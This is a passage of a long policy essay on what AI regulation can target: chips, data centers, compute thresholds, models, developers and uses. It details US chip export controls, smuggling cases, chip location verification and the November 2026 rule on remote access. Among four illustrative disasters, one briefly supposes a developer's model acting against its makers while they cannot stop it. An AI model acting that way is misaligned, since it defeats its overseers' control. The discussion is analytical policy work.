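# What AI regulation should target: chips, data centers, electricity, models, developers or uses

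## What a rule can attach to, and how to judge the choice

AI regulation consists of the statutes, executive orders, export rules and treaties that governments use to try to limit the harm from artificial intelligence while keeping its benefits. Most of it is new. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law. The subjects range from faked videos to biased hiring software to systems that escape human control.

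A smaller set of laws and proposals deals with frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) and catastrophic risk (mass casualties, enormous damage or loss of human control over AI). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) found that three states had statutes on frontier developers' safety frameworks, that many measures were before Congress, and that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. Anyone drafting such a law has to decide what it attaches to, and there are more options than the public debate suggests.

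### One model, from chip to use

Building a large language model starts with chips. Nvidia and a few rivals design them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes roughly nine in ten of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Export controls apply at this stage, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, under terms it has rewritten several times.

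The chips go by the thousand into a data center, which may belong to the company building the model or to a cloud provider that rents out time on the machines over a network. Under the rental arrangement, called remote access, the customer never takes delivery of a chip. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required anyone holding a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and capacity. A data center also needs a great deal of electricity, so a government could set conditions on its grid connection or on the permit for an on-site power plant. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act already lets regulators weigh a model's estimated energy consumption when they decide whether it poses systemic risk.

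The training run, the long computation that creates the model, comes next. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. FLOP counts the work done, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 3,200 years to do 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about four months. A model's total is called its training compute, and several laws attach to it, including the AI Act at 10^25 FLOP and Biden's order at 10^26. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

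The training run produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Whoever has the file can run the model and alter it without the developer's help, so a rule might require the developer to guard it against theft. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. At the end of 2025 they trailed the best closed models by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without the file, by training a new model on the original's answers, a method known as distillation.

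The company behind the file is called the frontier developer. Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can sue a frontier developer for up to $1 million if it fails to report safety incidents or breaks its own safety framework. The developer may use the model for its own research or software before any outsider sees it, which is called internal deployment. It may then release the model to customers, and the federal government has been intervening at that point. The last possible target is use. Each answer the model gives takes further computation, called inference, and the operations this requires are called inference compute. Rules on use vary the most. Illinois, for example, bans AI therapy chatbots.

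One company can work at several of these points. Google designs chips, rents out data centers, supplies data, trains models and sells applications, so a rule on any one of those activities reaches only part of the firm. The points also differ in what a rule can distinguish. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a limit on chips cannot separate medical research from weapons work, because the same chip serves both. A rule on uses can make that distinction, but someone then has to monitor billions of uses.

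### Trigger, duty and enforcement

Calling a law "a chip rule" or "a model rule" hides the fact that its parts may concern different things. The Regulatory Review's *Regulation’s Four Core Components* (2012) breaks any regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. For AI it helps to split the target as well. The trigger is the test that decides whether the rule applies. The duty is what the rule then requires. The point of enforcement is the party that officials inspect or punish. An invented statute shows the three coming apart:

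> Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must keep a written plan for protecting all its models, staff and facilities against theft and sabotage, and must report serious incidents to the Agency within 15 days. The Agency may inspect the company, and may demand usage records from any data center that has served it. A company that breaks these rules is liable to a fine of up to $10 million.

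A property of a model triggers the rule, but the duty covers the whole company, including models far too small to meet the trigger and people who never work on a model. Officials look for evidence at both the company and its landlord, but only the company pays the fine.

Suppose that firm A has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and also keeps a small one with specialist knowledge of viruses. Its plan covers both models. Firm B has only the small virus model and has no obligations to the Agency. Some may see this as a serious gap and others as an acceptable result of leaving small firms alone, but it results from the trigger, so rewriting the duty would not remove it.

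Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe this kind of hybrid as a possible stepping stone to the trigger they prefer, which also depends on the company. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a similar design. It covered models above 10^26 FLOP that also cost at least $100 million in compute. It required their developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", and it let the attorney general seek damages. Many critics objected to the 10^26 figure. If they were right, that was a reason to change the trigger, but it didn't settle whether developers should have to write safety plans.

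Duties also differ from one another. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* distinguishes commands to use some means from commands to reach or avoid some end, and commands about one component from commands about the whole problem. A duty to encrypt a model's weights prescribes a means for one component. A duty to prevent theft of the weights sets an end for the same component and leaves the method to the developer. A duty to run a risk-management program prescribes a means for the whole problem.

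On enforcement, Curl and Rozenshtein say lawmakers should ask whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency has the authority, staff and money to act, and whether the penalty would deter violations. On deterrence, they cite research on crime, which finds that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. A large fine therefore deters less than its size suggests if there are no inspectors to enforce it.

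### Proxies and their two errors

Lawmakers cannot directly measure how dangerous a model is, so they use a proxy that they can measure, such as training compute.

A rule that targets a proxy can cover too much, which lawyers call overinclusive, or too little, which they call underinclusive. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates both with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's famous example of a ban on vehicles in a park. If the purpose is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is overinclusive because it shuts out vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is to stop loud music, it is underinclusive because people can carry speakers in by hand. Rules with these flaws can still be useful. Some driving at 60 miles an hour is safe and some at 50 is not, but drivers can follow a 55 limit, and police can enforce it, far more easily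 than an order to "drive safely".

The errors grow as technology advances. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept catching up, so the government raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994 and by stages to 85,000 million in 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the measure stayed in force until 2006.

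A limit on training compute becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross the limit, including some well behind the leaders. Better methods also let models below the limit do what once took a model above it. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to label images with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. The limit also misses improvements that come from inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that does better on many tasks when it gets more computation per question.

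Part of the trouble is that "frontier" has two meanings. Toner and Fist, in their summary of a series of expert workshops on frontier regulation, distinguish models at the current cutting edge from models above some level of risk. A fixed threshold may pick out both groups when a legislature adopts it but neither very well a few years later. Toner and Fist would target models at the cutting edge, where uncertainty is greatest, and have the regulator update the criteria regularly. Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to identify developers that deserve a closer look.

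### Four tests for any bill

The test of observability is whether an inspector who distrusts the company could still find out if the rule applies to it. Chip shipments cross borders, and satellites can photograph some data centers, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that the size of a training data set may be entirely invisible from outside. Timing also matters, because a duty to take care during training can hardly depend on a number that is available only a year later. A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, but it learns how the model scores on safety tests only when there is a model to test, and how many people depend on it only after release. The company also should not be the only judge of whether it is covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI as a warning that firms left to decide this for themselves may largely fail to comply.

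*What is the easiest way to stay just outside the rule, and would the most dangerous party take it?* American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid attention split large sums into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expect similar accounting tricks around compute thresholds. States also find ways around rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union developed a missile that came down before completing a full orbit. Some evasion is easier to handle. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that if a developer spreads its spending over several subsidiaries, courts and regulators already have doctrines for treating companies under common control as one, and that the tactic would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Evasion is also different from obsolescence, in which a rule stops working even though nobody is evading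 it.

Opponents of a bill usually raise its effect on innovation first, often as a general complaint about burden. A more precise test is to ask who must comply without posing the danger the rule addresses, and what they will stop doing as a result. The answer depends on both the rule's trigger and the duty it imposes. A high compute threshold exempts small developers, since the training runs it covers cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing test results that a company already produces for itself costs little. Extensive mandatory testing costs more, and large firms absorb the expense more easily than small ones, so a rule meant to restrain the leading firms can protect them from smaller competitors.

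*At what moment in a particular disaster would this rule have prevented the harm or given warning of it?* This question tests whether a rule suits catastrophic risk, and a bill can do well on the other three and still fail it. Liability after the event gives companies a reason to be careful, but it can't undo mass deaths, and a company may owe more than it can pay. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore see prevention as most valuable where harm is irreversible, but caution that it requires lawmakers to predict the harm.

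The question needs definite disasters to work on, and four will serve:

- A small group uses a model to help it make a biological weapon.
- Attackers set AI agents on thousands of computer networks at once, hospitals and power grids among them.
- A developer's own model, at work inside the company, acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it.
- Someone trains a frontier model outside the rules, in another country or on chips that no regulator has counted.

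### Where the main camps stand

Some people would regulate physical inputs first, because chips, data centers and power are scarce, measurable and hard to hide. Caputo (2025) sets out the argument that officials who track these resources can see which companies are scaling up and roughly predict what the next model will be able to do. Caputo also sees growing evidence that progress no longer depends on ever larger pretraining runs (the first and traditionally the biggest stage of training), which would make those predictions less reliable.

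Others would regulate models, attaching duties to each one that meets some test of size or ability. Their best argument is that a flaw in a base model can spread to every application built on it, so it makes sense to look for the flaw once, in the base model. It is hard to find a test that stays accurate and to say when an altered model counts as a new one.

A third group, most clearly Ball and Ramakrishnan, would regulate the few companies at the frontier, whatever models they build. These companies change more slowly than their products, and some dangers, such as a saboteur on the staff, are not properties of a model. But such a rule could miss a dangerous model from a small firm.

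The remaining camp would regulate uses and leave the technology alone. Its supporters argue that this leaves developers free to experiment, that harm depends on what people do with a tool, and that agencies already policing medicine, hiring or finance can apply their existing rules. Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that product rules weigh each harm separately, with no way to set it against the good the same system does elsewhere, and that they do not reach a model its developer runs only in-house. He wants policy aimed at inputs instead, which for him include compute, data, models and developers, so his position overlaps with three of the camps.

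## Regulating chips

The supply of AI chips has bottlenecks besides Nvidia and TSMC. Only three companies make the fast memory stacked beside the processor, and the largest, South Korea's SK Hynix, has roughly 60 percent of that market, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A government with leverage over a handful of firms can therefore regulate almost every advanced chip before anyone uses it.

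Chips are also physical objects that officials can count, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that governments can deny them to particular buyers. Governments can do neither with an algorithm, which an engineer can carry to a new employer in her head.

So far, American law on AI chips consists almost entirely of export controls. These apply when a chip leaves the United States or changes hands abroad, and they don't limit how many chips a company can buy for a data center in Texas.

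### A license, step by step

Suppose an American distributor wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai. It first has to classify the product. The export regulations sort goods into numbered categories, and a chip enters the strictest AI category, 3A090.a, mainly on the strength of its total processing performance, or TPP:

> TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count that as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with, and if it can handle several sizes, the highest TPP counts. An H200 working with 16-bit numbers peaks at 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. With 8-bit numbers it runs twice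 as fast, so the TPP is the same. The category covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so the H200 is well inside it.

The distributor next checks the destination. China is in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under an American arms embargo, so the sale needs a license. It then has to identify the end user, because the regulations bar military users and blacklisted companies even when the chip itself might qualify.

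An application to export advanced chips to China goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, which consults other agencies. Until January 2026 it would almost certainly have failed, because the policy was a presumption of denial. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from its memory, matters because a chip running a finished model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

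The manufacturers' specifications place four chips as follows:

| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for China under the January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The rule's limit on total processing performance (TPP) is barely above the TPP of AMD's MI325X, and the rule names both that chip and Nvidia's H200 as examples of what it allows. Officials seem to have chosen the products first and then set the limit to fit them.

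As a condition of export, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that the customer screens its own users. It must also list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Before the chips leave, an American laboratory with no stake in the deal must confirm their specifications, though it may test only a sample of each batch. The testing brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where a 25 percent import tariff applies to them. CNAS suggests that this may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

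The first half of this process is fairly easy to observe. A laboratory can check a chip's TPP without trusting the seller, and the Bureau expected only about 100 extra applications a year, few enough for officials to read each one. The second half depends on promises about what happens after the chips reach China. CNAS calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", partly because they rely on Chinese cloud companies to report customers even when Chinese law obliges those companies to help the military.

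### Building to the line

Chipmakers can design products to stay under a published threshold. The first controls, in October 2022, counted both a chip's processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links. A year later the government stopped counting link speed, and Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the newly restricted products, along with the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games.

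Nvidia then made the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under a 2,400 threshold in the 2023 rules. That was about 15 percent of the H200's TPP, but the H20 kept more than 80 percent of the H200's memory bandwidth, so it ran trained models well. In April 2025 the government required a license for that chip too. All of this was legal and public, and the chips kept shipping during the year officials took to close the first gap and the year and a half they took to close the second.

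### A limit per chip does not limit the total

Computing power adds up across chips, so a buyer who can't get 1,000 Blackwell B200s can get the same TPP from about 2,300 H200s, though this takes more electricity, networking and engineering. The January 2026 rule therefore caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

CNAS estimated that the cap allows 890,000 H200-equivalents, which is half the number sold to American buyers. It started from an estimated two million H200s sold worldwide, added the equivalent of another 97,000 for AMD's MI325X, and assumed that 85 percent of the total, or about 1.8 million, had gone to American buyers. The 890,000 is more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026 and close to everything OpenAI had in operation at the end of 2025. If the government licensed every type of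 chip that the rule newly allows, the figure would rise to 2.3 million.

An H200 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so 890,000 of them at peak speed would reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, in about 31 hours. In practice, training runs reach perhaps a third of peak speed, and nobody would gather all those chips in one place. Still, each chip passes the per-chip test, and together they could train several frontier models a year.

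The cap also rises with American purchases because it is a ratio, and the administration can approve exports above it. CNAS treats the rule more as a statement of current policy than as a hard constraint.

So far, China has taken much less than the cap allows. CNAS reported that Chinese customs officials were telling agents the H200 could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies to buy it only if necessary. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

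### Limits by country and by owner

The Biden administration had tried to limit total chip exports directly. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced what became known as the diffusion rule, which covered advanced chips worldwide and the weights of some closed models. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and each country in between received an allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, enough for about 50,000 H200s. Approved data center operators could receive larger amounts. Since the allowance was in TPP, a country could not get more total performance by ordering weaker chips.

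The Biden administration's chip export rule was a response to Chinese purchases through third countries. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) cited a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report on an underground network that moved Nvidia chips into China, partly through sellers in Singapore. To prevent such smuggling, the rule would have made startups in countries such as India and Poland compete for chips under a national quota. Nvidia called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'* reported. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, so the country limits never had a practical effect.

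Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or another D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the buyer operates. After the diffusion rule lapsed, some exporters asked whether this requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that it did. An exporter therefore needs a license to sell these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but may not need one to sell them to a Malaysian-owned company there. The guidance let bona fide data center operators keep using chips they already had.

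This covers a Chinese firm that opens an office abroad, but not one that finds a local owner to buy chips in its place. Ownership is also much harder to check than a chip's total processing performance (TPP).

### Smuggling

The best-documented cases come from prosecutions. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips. In a related case, prosecutors said workers at American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

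The total number of smuggled chips is probably far larger. In a 2025 CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a wide range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The middle estimate is about a sixth of what the January 2026 cap would allow China to buy legally, so licensing policy matters at least as much as smuggling for China's total computing power.

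In late 2026 the dispute centered on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported documents showing $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, a measure of the company's business and not of how many chips were diverted. According to Tangermann's *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a House panel on December 1 that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. The headline goes further than the testimony. Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026) summarized Huang's defense as a claim that he had not known. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, lists smuggling, intermediaries in third countries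 and remote access as the three main ways around the controls.

Front companies can also order chips directly from the manufacturer. According to CNAS, researchers found in 2024 that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company under American sanctions, had probably used a firm called Sophgo to order nearly three million chips from TSMC. Tracking Nvidia's chips would not have revealed this, because no Nvidia product crossed a border.

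### Finding out where a chip is

An export license specifies a chip's destination when it ships, but the chip then works for years. Location verification would check whether the chip is still at that destination, and there are three main ways to do it.

To check where chips are, an inspector can visit the data center and compare serial numbers with the sales records. The company can also sign a statement of the chips' location, which is inexpensive but reliable only if the company is honest. Alternatively, a server can send the chip a request and time the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be.

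Timing a chip's reply shows how far away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip there takes at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer.

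The method can easily tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Beijing, but not whether it is in Hong Kong or across the border in Shenzhen. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can send replies from Singapore for a chip that is somewhere else. A chip that never goes online sends no reply, so the law would have to treat a missing reply as a violation.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" of its choice. The options include software, firmware and hardware features, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes the sound practical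 objection that if audits are "periodic", operators who know when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors give short notice for that reason.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's recollection.

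On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its tool Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It does this using data from the servers and the delay in communications, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the wider program as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

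Some form of this is possible, but it covers few chips. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data center chips. CNAS cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the H100 and H200 generation alone by the end of 2025, or about 43 for every chip the tool covers. The requirement leaves out foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, so a front company has an incentive to claim it isn't one. Nvidia also runs the scheme and profits from the sales, so Commerce would need its own way to check the results.

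The Chip Security Act was close to passage in early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that Scott had backed a group of chip bills for the annual defense package, and Faisal says his was the last approval needed to attach them. The group also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licenses, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. None of these bills was law yet.

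### What a chip could enforce by itself

Some proposals go beyond tracking a chip's location. A chip might count its own operations, work only with a current license, or shut down after a set number of FLOP. Foster has said he will introduce a bill requiring licenses to operate advanced chips.

Ansari sorted 20 such mechanisms, on and off the chip, by how close they are to working, and put on-chip metering in the group that still needs research and development. The cheapest of three metering designs would adapt the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100, which record operations, memory traffic and power. Engineers built those counters for debugging, and an operator who controls the chip's firmware can access them. A second design scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to cut off essential circuits. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors,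 and together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but every block would be physically exposed. A third design puts one supervising processor in a sealed enclosure between the chip and the outside world. This processor would be easier to protect, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the chip.

Ansari cites estimates that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have it. If work started in January 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips already in service would be unaffected. Ansari also argues that the standard should be that tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear safeguards, because no hardware will resist a determined state indefinitely. The treaty proposals that call for chip registries and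 FLOP caps depend on the least mature of these tools.

Nvidia objects in principle to remote shutdown. *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) quotes a company statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. This is a serious argument against chips that hackers could switch off, since hospitals and banks will run on the same hardware. It is a weaker argument against chips that only report their location.

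### Who pays

The clearest cost is lost sales. When the H20 became subject to a license requirement in April 2025, Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, and AMD expected about $800 million for its own restricted chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Much of the loss came from the timing, because Nvidia had built the H20 for China and was left with stock and purchase commitments.

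Losing China as a customer for general products costs American firms less while chips are in short supply, because they can sell to other buyers. The H200 uses the same TSMC production process and packaging as the better Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive described its most advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. If the shortage ends, the same export control will cost American firms much more.

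Opponents of the controls also argue that restricting sales pushes China to learn to do without American chips. But China was pursuing substitutes anyway, and it discouraged H200 purchases when Washington allowed them, which suggests that sales would not keep it dependent for long. It is uncertain how quickly China will produce those substitutes. CNAS's estimate of Chinese output in 2026, 390,000 H200-equivalents, comes from averaging one forecast of 300,000 Huawei chips and another of 700,000. If domestic production grows quickly, export controls will lose their ability to limit China's total chip supply.

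Export controls also burden allied buyers, since the January rule protects American customers from delay but not allied ones. Allies' access to chips depends on American diplomacy as well. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would remove the United Arab Emirates from Country Group D:4, one of the groups whose members have needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023, and cited the country's support for American security interests. Data center operators in countries whose standing is uncertain can't plan around such decisions.

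### What a chip rule can't see

The same chip can be used for medical research or weapons work, and neither its total processing performance (TPP) nor a check of its location shows which. Even a perfect on-chip meter would count operations without identifying their purpose.

Export controls therefore matter most for one of the four disasters set out earlier, in which someone trains a frontier model beyond the regulators' reach. They can make that training run slower, smaller and more expensive. CNAS points out that the American lead will widen if American computing power keeps tripling every year while exports to China stay fixed. But a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world, and a lagging developer can close part of the gap by distillation, which needs far fewer chips.

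The controls do little about the other three. A small group seeking help with a biological weapon will use an existing model, on a few chips or through someone else's service. Attackers who run AI agents against hospitals can use existing models through stolen accounts. A developer in California that loses control of its own model will have bought all its chips legally. And a company in Shenzhen that rents H200s in Malaysia imports nothing, which is why the Commerce Department issued a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

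## Regulating data centers and rented computing power

The Shanghai startup INF Tech has been training AI systems for finance and science on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules aim to keep out of China. The chips are in an Indonesian data center, and INF Tech uses them remotely. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) also describes larger arrangements. In December 2025 a Japanese cloud provider agreed to rent 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for $1.2 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

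Renting the chips did not break American law. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, the bureau did not consider software exported if a foreign customer could use it on an American server but couldn't download it.

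### What the operator knows

A cloud provider learns a good deal about a customer without looking at the customer's work. It has the customer's name, address and source of payment. Because it bills for chips, it also knows how many the customer reserved, of what type and for how long. From those figures it can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. A customer with 1,000 H200s for 60 days can't have done more than about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

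The provider can also measure power use and network traffic. A training run keeps its chips busy together for weeks and exchanges little data with the outside world, while a chatbot service receives many small requests, whose number varies with the time of day. A provider can often tell the two apart from these patterns, but it can't tell what the model is for. Training on virus data uses power in much the same way whether the goal is to design a vaccine or a weapon.

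To learn the purpose, the provider would have to inspect the customer's code or data. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly for privacy, although they have the technical ability. Under some contracts, the operator knows even less. In co-location, the tenant brings its own servers and the landlord supplies space, power and cooling, so the landlord may not know which chips are in the racks. If a reseller rents the chips and then rents them to others, the operator's customer is the reseller, and the operator may not know who uses the chips.

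A customer can also lie. Shell companies hide the real owner, and virtual private networks disguise where a user is connecting from.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department closed part of the gap with an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on November 19, 2026, before public comment, with comments open until January 19. Because of an executive order on terminology, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", so its "advanced SI semiconductors" are AI chips.

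The rule still regulates the movement of chips and doesn't redefine renting as an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or resells or transfers them abroad, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), added up across chips.

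That is about 760 H200s or 330 Blackwell B200s. INF Tech is at roughly seven times the threshold if its chips are B200s, and Tencent's deal is at 45 times. Training a frontier model takes far more. At peak speed, 760 H200s would need over four years to do 10^26 FLOP. Tan thinks even INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough only to fine-tune a frontier model (adapt it with further training), not to train a new one. The low threshold makes more sense for running finished models, which the bureau's stated purpose also covers, because several hundred chips can serve many users.

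Suppose a Malaysian-owned cloud company orders 2,000 H200s and plans to rent half of them to a firm in Shenzhen. Those 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP, so the exporter needs a license, which the bureau will consider case by case. If the company instead buys the chips for a Malaysian bank and switches 1,000 of them to the Shenzhen firm a year later, the cloud company needs a license for the change of use. If it rents only 700 to the Shenzhen firm, it stays under the threshold.

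Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Because the chips are already abroad, Washington's main leverage is its control over future shipments. That should work better on operators that want Nvidia's next generation of chips than on those that already have all the chips they need.

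The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. This exemption keeps a lot of ordinary commerce free of licensing, but it depends on the purpose of the workload, which is the hardest thing for operators to observe. A Chinese social media company might rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use 2,000 of them to train a language model at night. Its provider would have to study the activity closely, or inspect the work itself, to find out.

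### Five more countries

The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Commerce can add other countries. Under the May 2026 guidance, an exporter might have been able to sell chips to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia without a license, but now it needs one regardless of who the company's customers are.

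*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) objects that the rule does not give evidence for each country it chose. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls for governments that tolerate evasion.

Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country requirement if reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American companies must file these reports monthly, while Morrison Foerster writes that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Singapore still needs a license to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

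The reports will give officials a regular record of where American companies are installing chips, but not of what customers do with them.

### Can the bureau enforce it?

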